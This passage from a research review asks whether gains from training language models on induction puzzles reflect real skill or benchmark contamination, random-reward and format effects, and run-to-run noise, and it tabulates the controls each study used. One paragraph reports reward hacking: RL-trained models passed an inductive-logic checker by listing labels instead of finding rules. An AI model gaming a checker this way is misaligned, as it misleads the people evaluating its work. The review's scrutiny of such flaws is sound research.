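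This supports the memory explanation, but Yan and colleagues partly assumed their conclusion, because they treated any question that went from wrong to right as leaked. They also used Minerva Math as a contaminated benchmark because its score had changed so much. However, in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of Minerva Math's 272 questions, so something other than word-for-word memory probably produced the gain on that benchmark.

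### Gains on problems that nobody had published

Mao and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that contamination doesn't explain all of the gains. They generated new school-style arithmetic problems and trained OLMo-2 on them with random rewards. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to an average of 40.3% when training started from one checkpoint shortly after the end of pretraining. The model could not have memorised these problems, although it had surely seen similar ones.

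Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When the prompt still asked the model to show its reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. Evidently, practice at responding to a mathematics prompt can be enough for a large gain. They think the training brought out an ability the model already had, but accept that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

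Chen and colleagues also say that random-reward gains extend beyond contaminated Qwen models. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. But they report signs of contamination on that benchmark in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1, so this is a poor test of whether gains are possible without contamination.

Random rewards can also do serious harm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which studies RL in a simplified sequence-generation task, finds that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. With a broad range of prompts, they made the model's output more random and its abilities collapsed. Detailed and accurate rewards could teach behaviour that the original model almost never produced, so RL does not always just bring out what a model already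 knows.

### Lucky training runs

The standard errors given earlier for the induction studies account only for chance in which questions a test contains. Training runs with identical settings can also produce different scores, because the model samples different attempts in each run. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, four runs with correct rewards started from the same model, which scored 2.5%, and finished between 61.5% and 90.5%.

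Training with random rewards gave even less predictable results. Of the eight runs behind the average of 40.3%, four finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, so a researcher who trained once from one checkpoint could find either a large gain or a loss.

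Results can vary unusually widely when a model starts at 2.5%, and the induction studies probably have much less noise, but their effects are also much smaller. Only repeated runs could show whether Absolute Zero's 5.1-point loss without induction is larger than the usual difference between two runs.

### What carries over to the induction studies

These findings raise the most doubt about Absolute Zero, because it starts from Qwen2.5-7B. That model can complete many old competition questions from memory, and it improved even when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers. Absolute Zero's gain in mathematics could therefore come largely from a change of style or format. The findings don't establish this, because Absolute Zero used correct rewards and trained on programs instead of mathematics problems.

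Contamination is less of a problem for comparisons between models trained in different ways. If two copies of Qwen have seen the same benchmark questions, contamination raises both scores, so the difference between them is more informative than either gain. This makes Hu and colleagues' comparison of induction with deduction more credible, along with Absolute Zero's comparison of training with and without induction. These comparisons could still mislead, because a model might learn a better answer format from one kind of puzzle than from another.

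Wu and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards added little to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hu and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models, so a large gain from format alone is less likely in their study, but the gains to be explained are small.

CoDI's 13-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B deserves more suspicion because Qwen3-8B shows signs of contamination. But Gemma and Llama also improved on that test, and memorisation by Qwen can't explain their gains.

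The results on code are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues tested mathematics benchmarks, so their findings don't show whether the models had seen HumanEval or MBPP, which are also old and public. But Case2Code and CodeSeq both improved Llama models, which rarely benefited from random or wrong rewards in mathematics. CodeSeq's run without the pass-rate term also came close to testing a format reward. That run barely raised the score on sequences, so practice at the format doesn't explain most of the improvement there.

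Supervised fine-tuning has no rewards, so experiments with random rewards don't apply to it directly. But Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo-2 on solutions with the numbers masked. Later checkpoints benefited most, even though the training did not teach them the numerical answers. Fine-tuning on worked puzzles could likewise improve how a model sets out its reasoning without teaching it to find rules.

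Even on inductive puzzles, a model can score better without getting better at induction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an inductive-logic benchmark whose checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels. Models trained with RL learned to list the labels of individual cases instead of finding a rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker rewarded these lists, which are the kind of lookup table described in the first section.

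### Which controls did the studies use?

The table marks a control only if the paper reports it, so a paper with a dash may still have used that control.

| Study | Equal training without induction | Deduction arm | Second model family | Repeated seeds | Contamination check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues (Case2Code) | Partly: the same code without the examples or requests | – | Yes | – | – |
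| Chen and colleagues (CodeSeq) | Partly: general instructions only | – | Yes | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Partly: mathematics problems, but a different amount | Yes | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues (Absolute Zero) | Partly: induction removed, perhaps with less practice overall | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Cao and colleagues | Partly: other puzzles, but different amounts of text | Yes | Yes | – | – |
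| Wang and colleagues (CoDI) | Partly: an equal budget for direct answers, which damaged the model | – | Yes | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | – |

("Repeated seeds" means training again with different random choices.)

Most of the studies used a second model family, which is better than usual in this field. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. The survey recommends testing more than one family, adding comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, and using benchmarks newer than the model.

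A random-reward run would be an inexpensive way to test whether induction explains the gains. Researchers could train a model on the same number sequences or grids, with the same prompts and number of steps, but decide each reward by a coin flip. If the model's mathematics score rose as much as it does with correct rewards, finding the rules could not explain the improvement.
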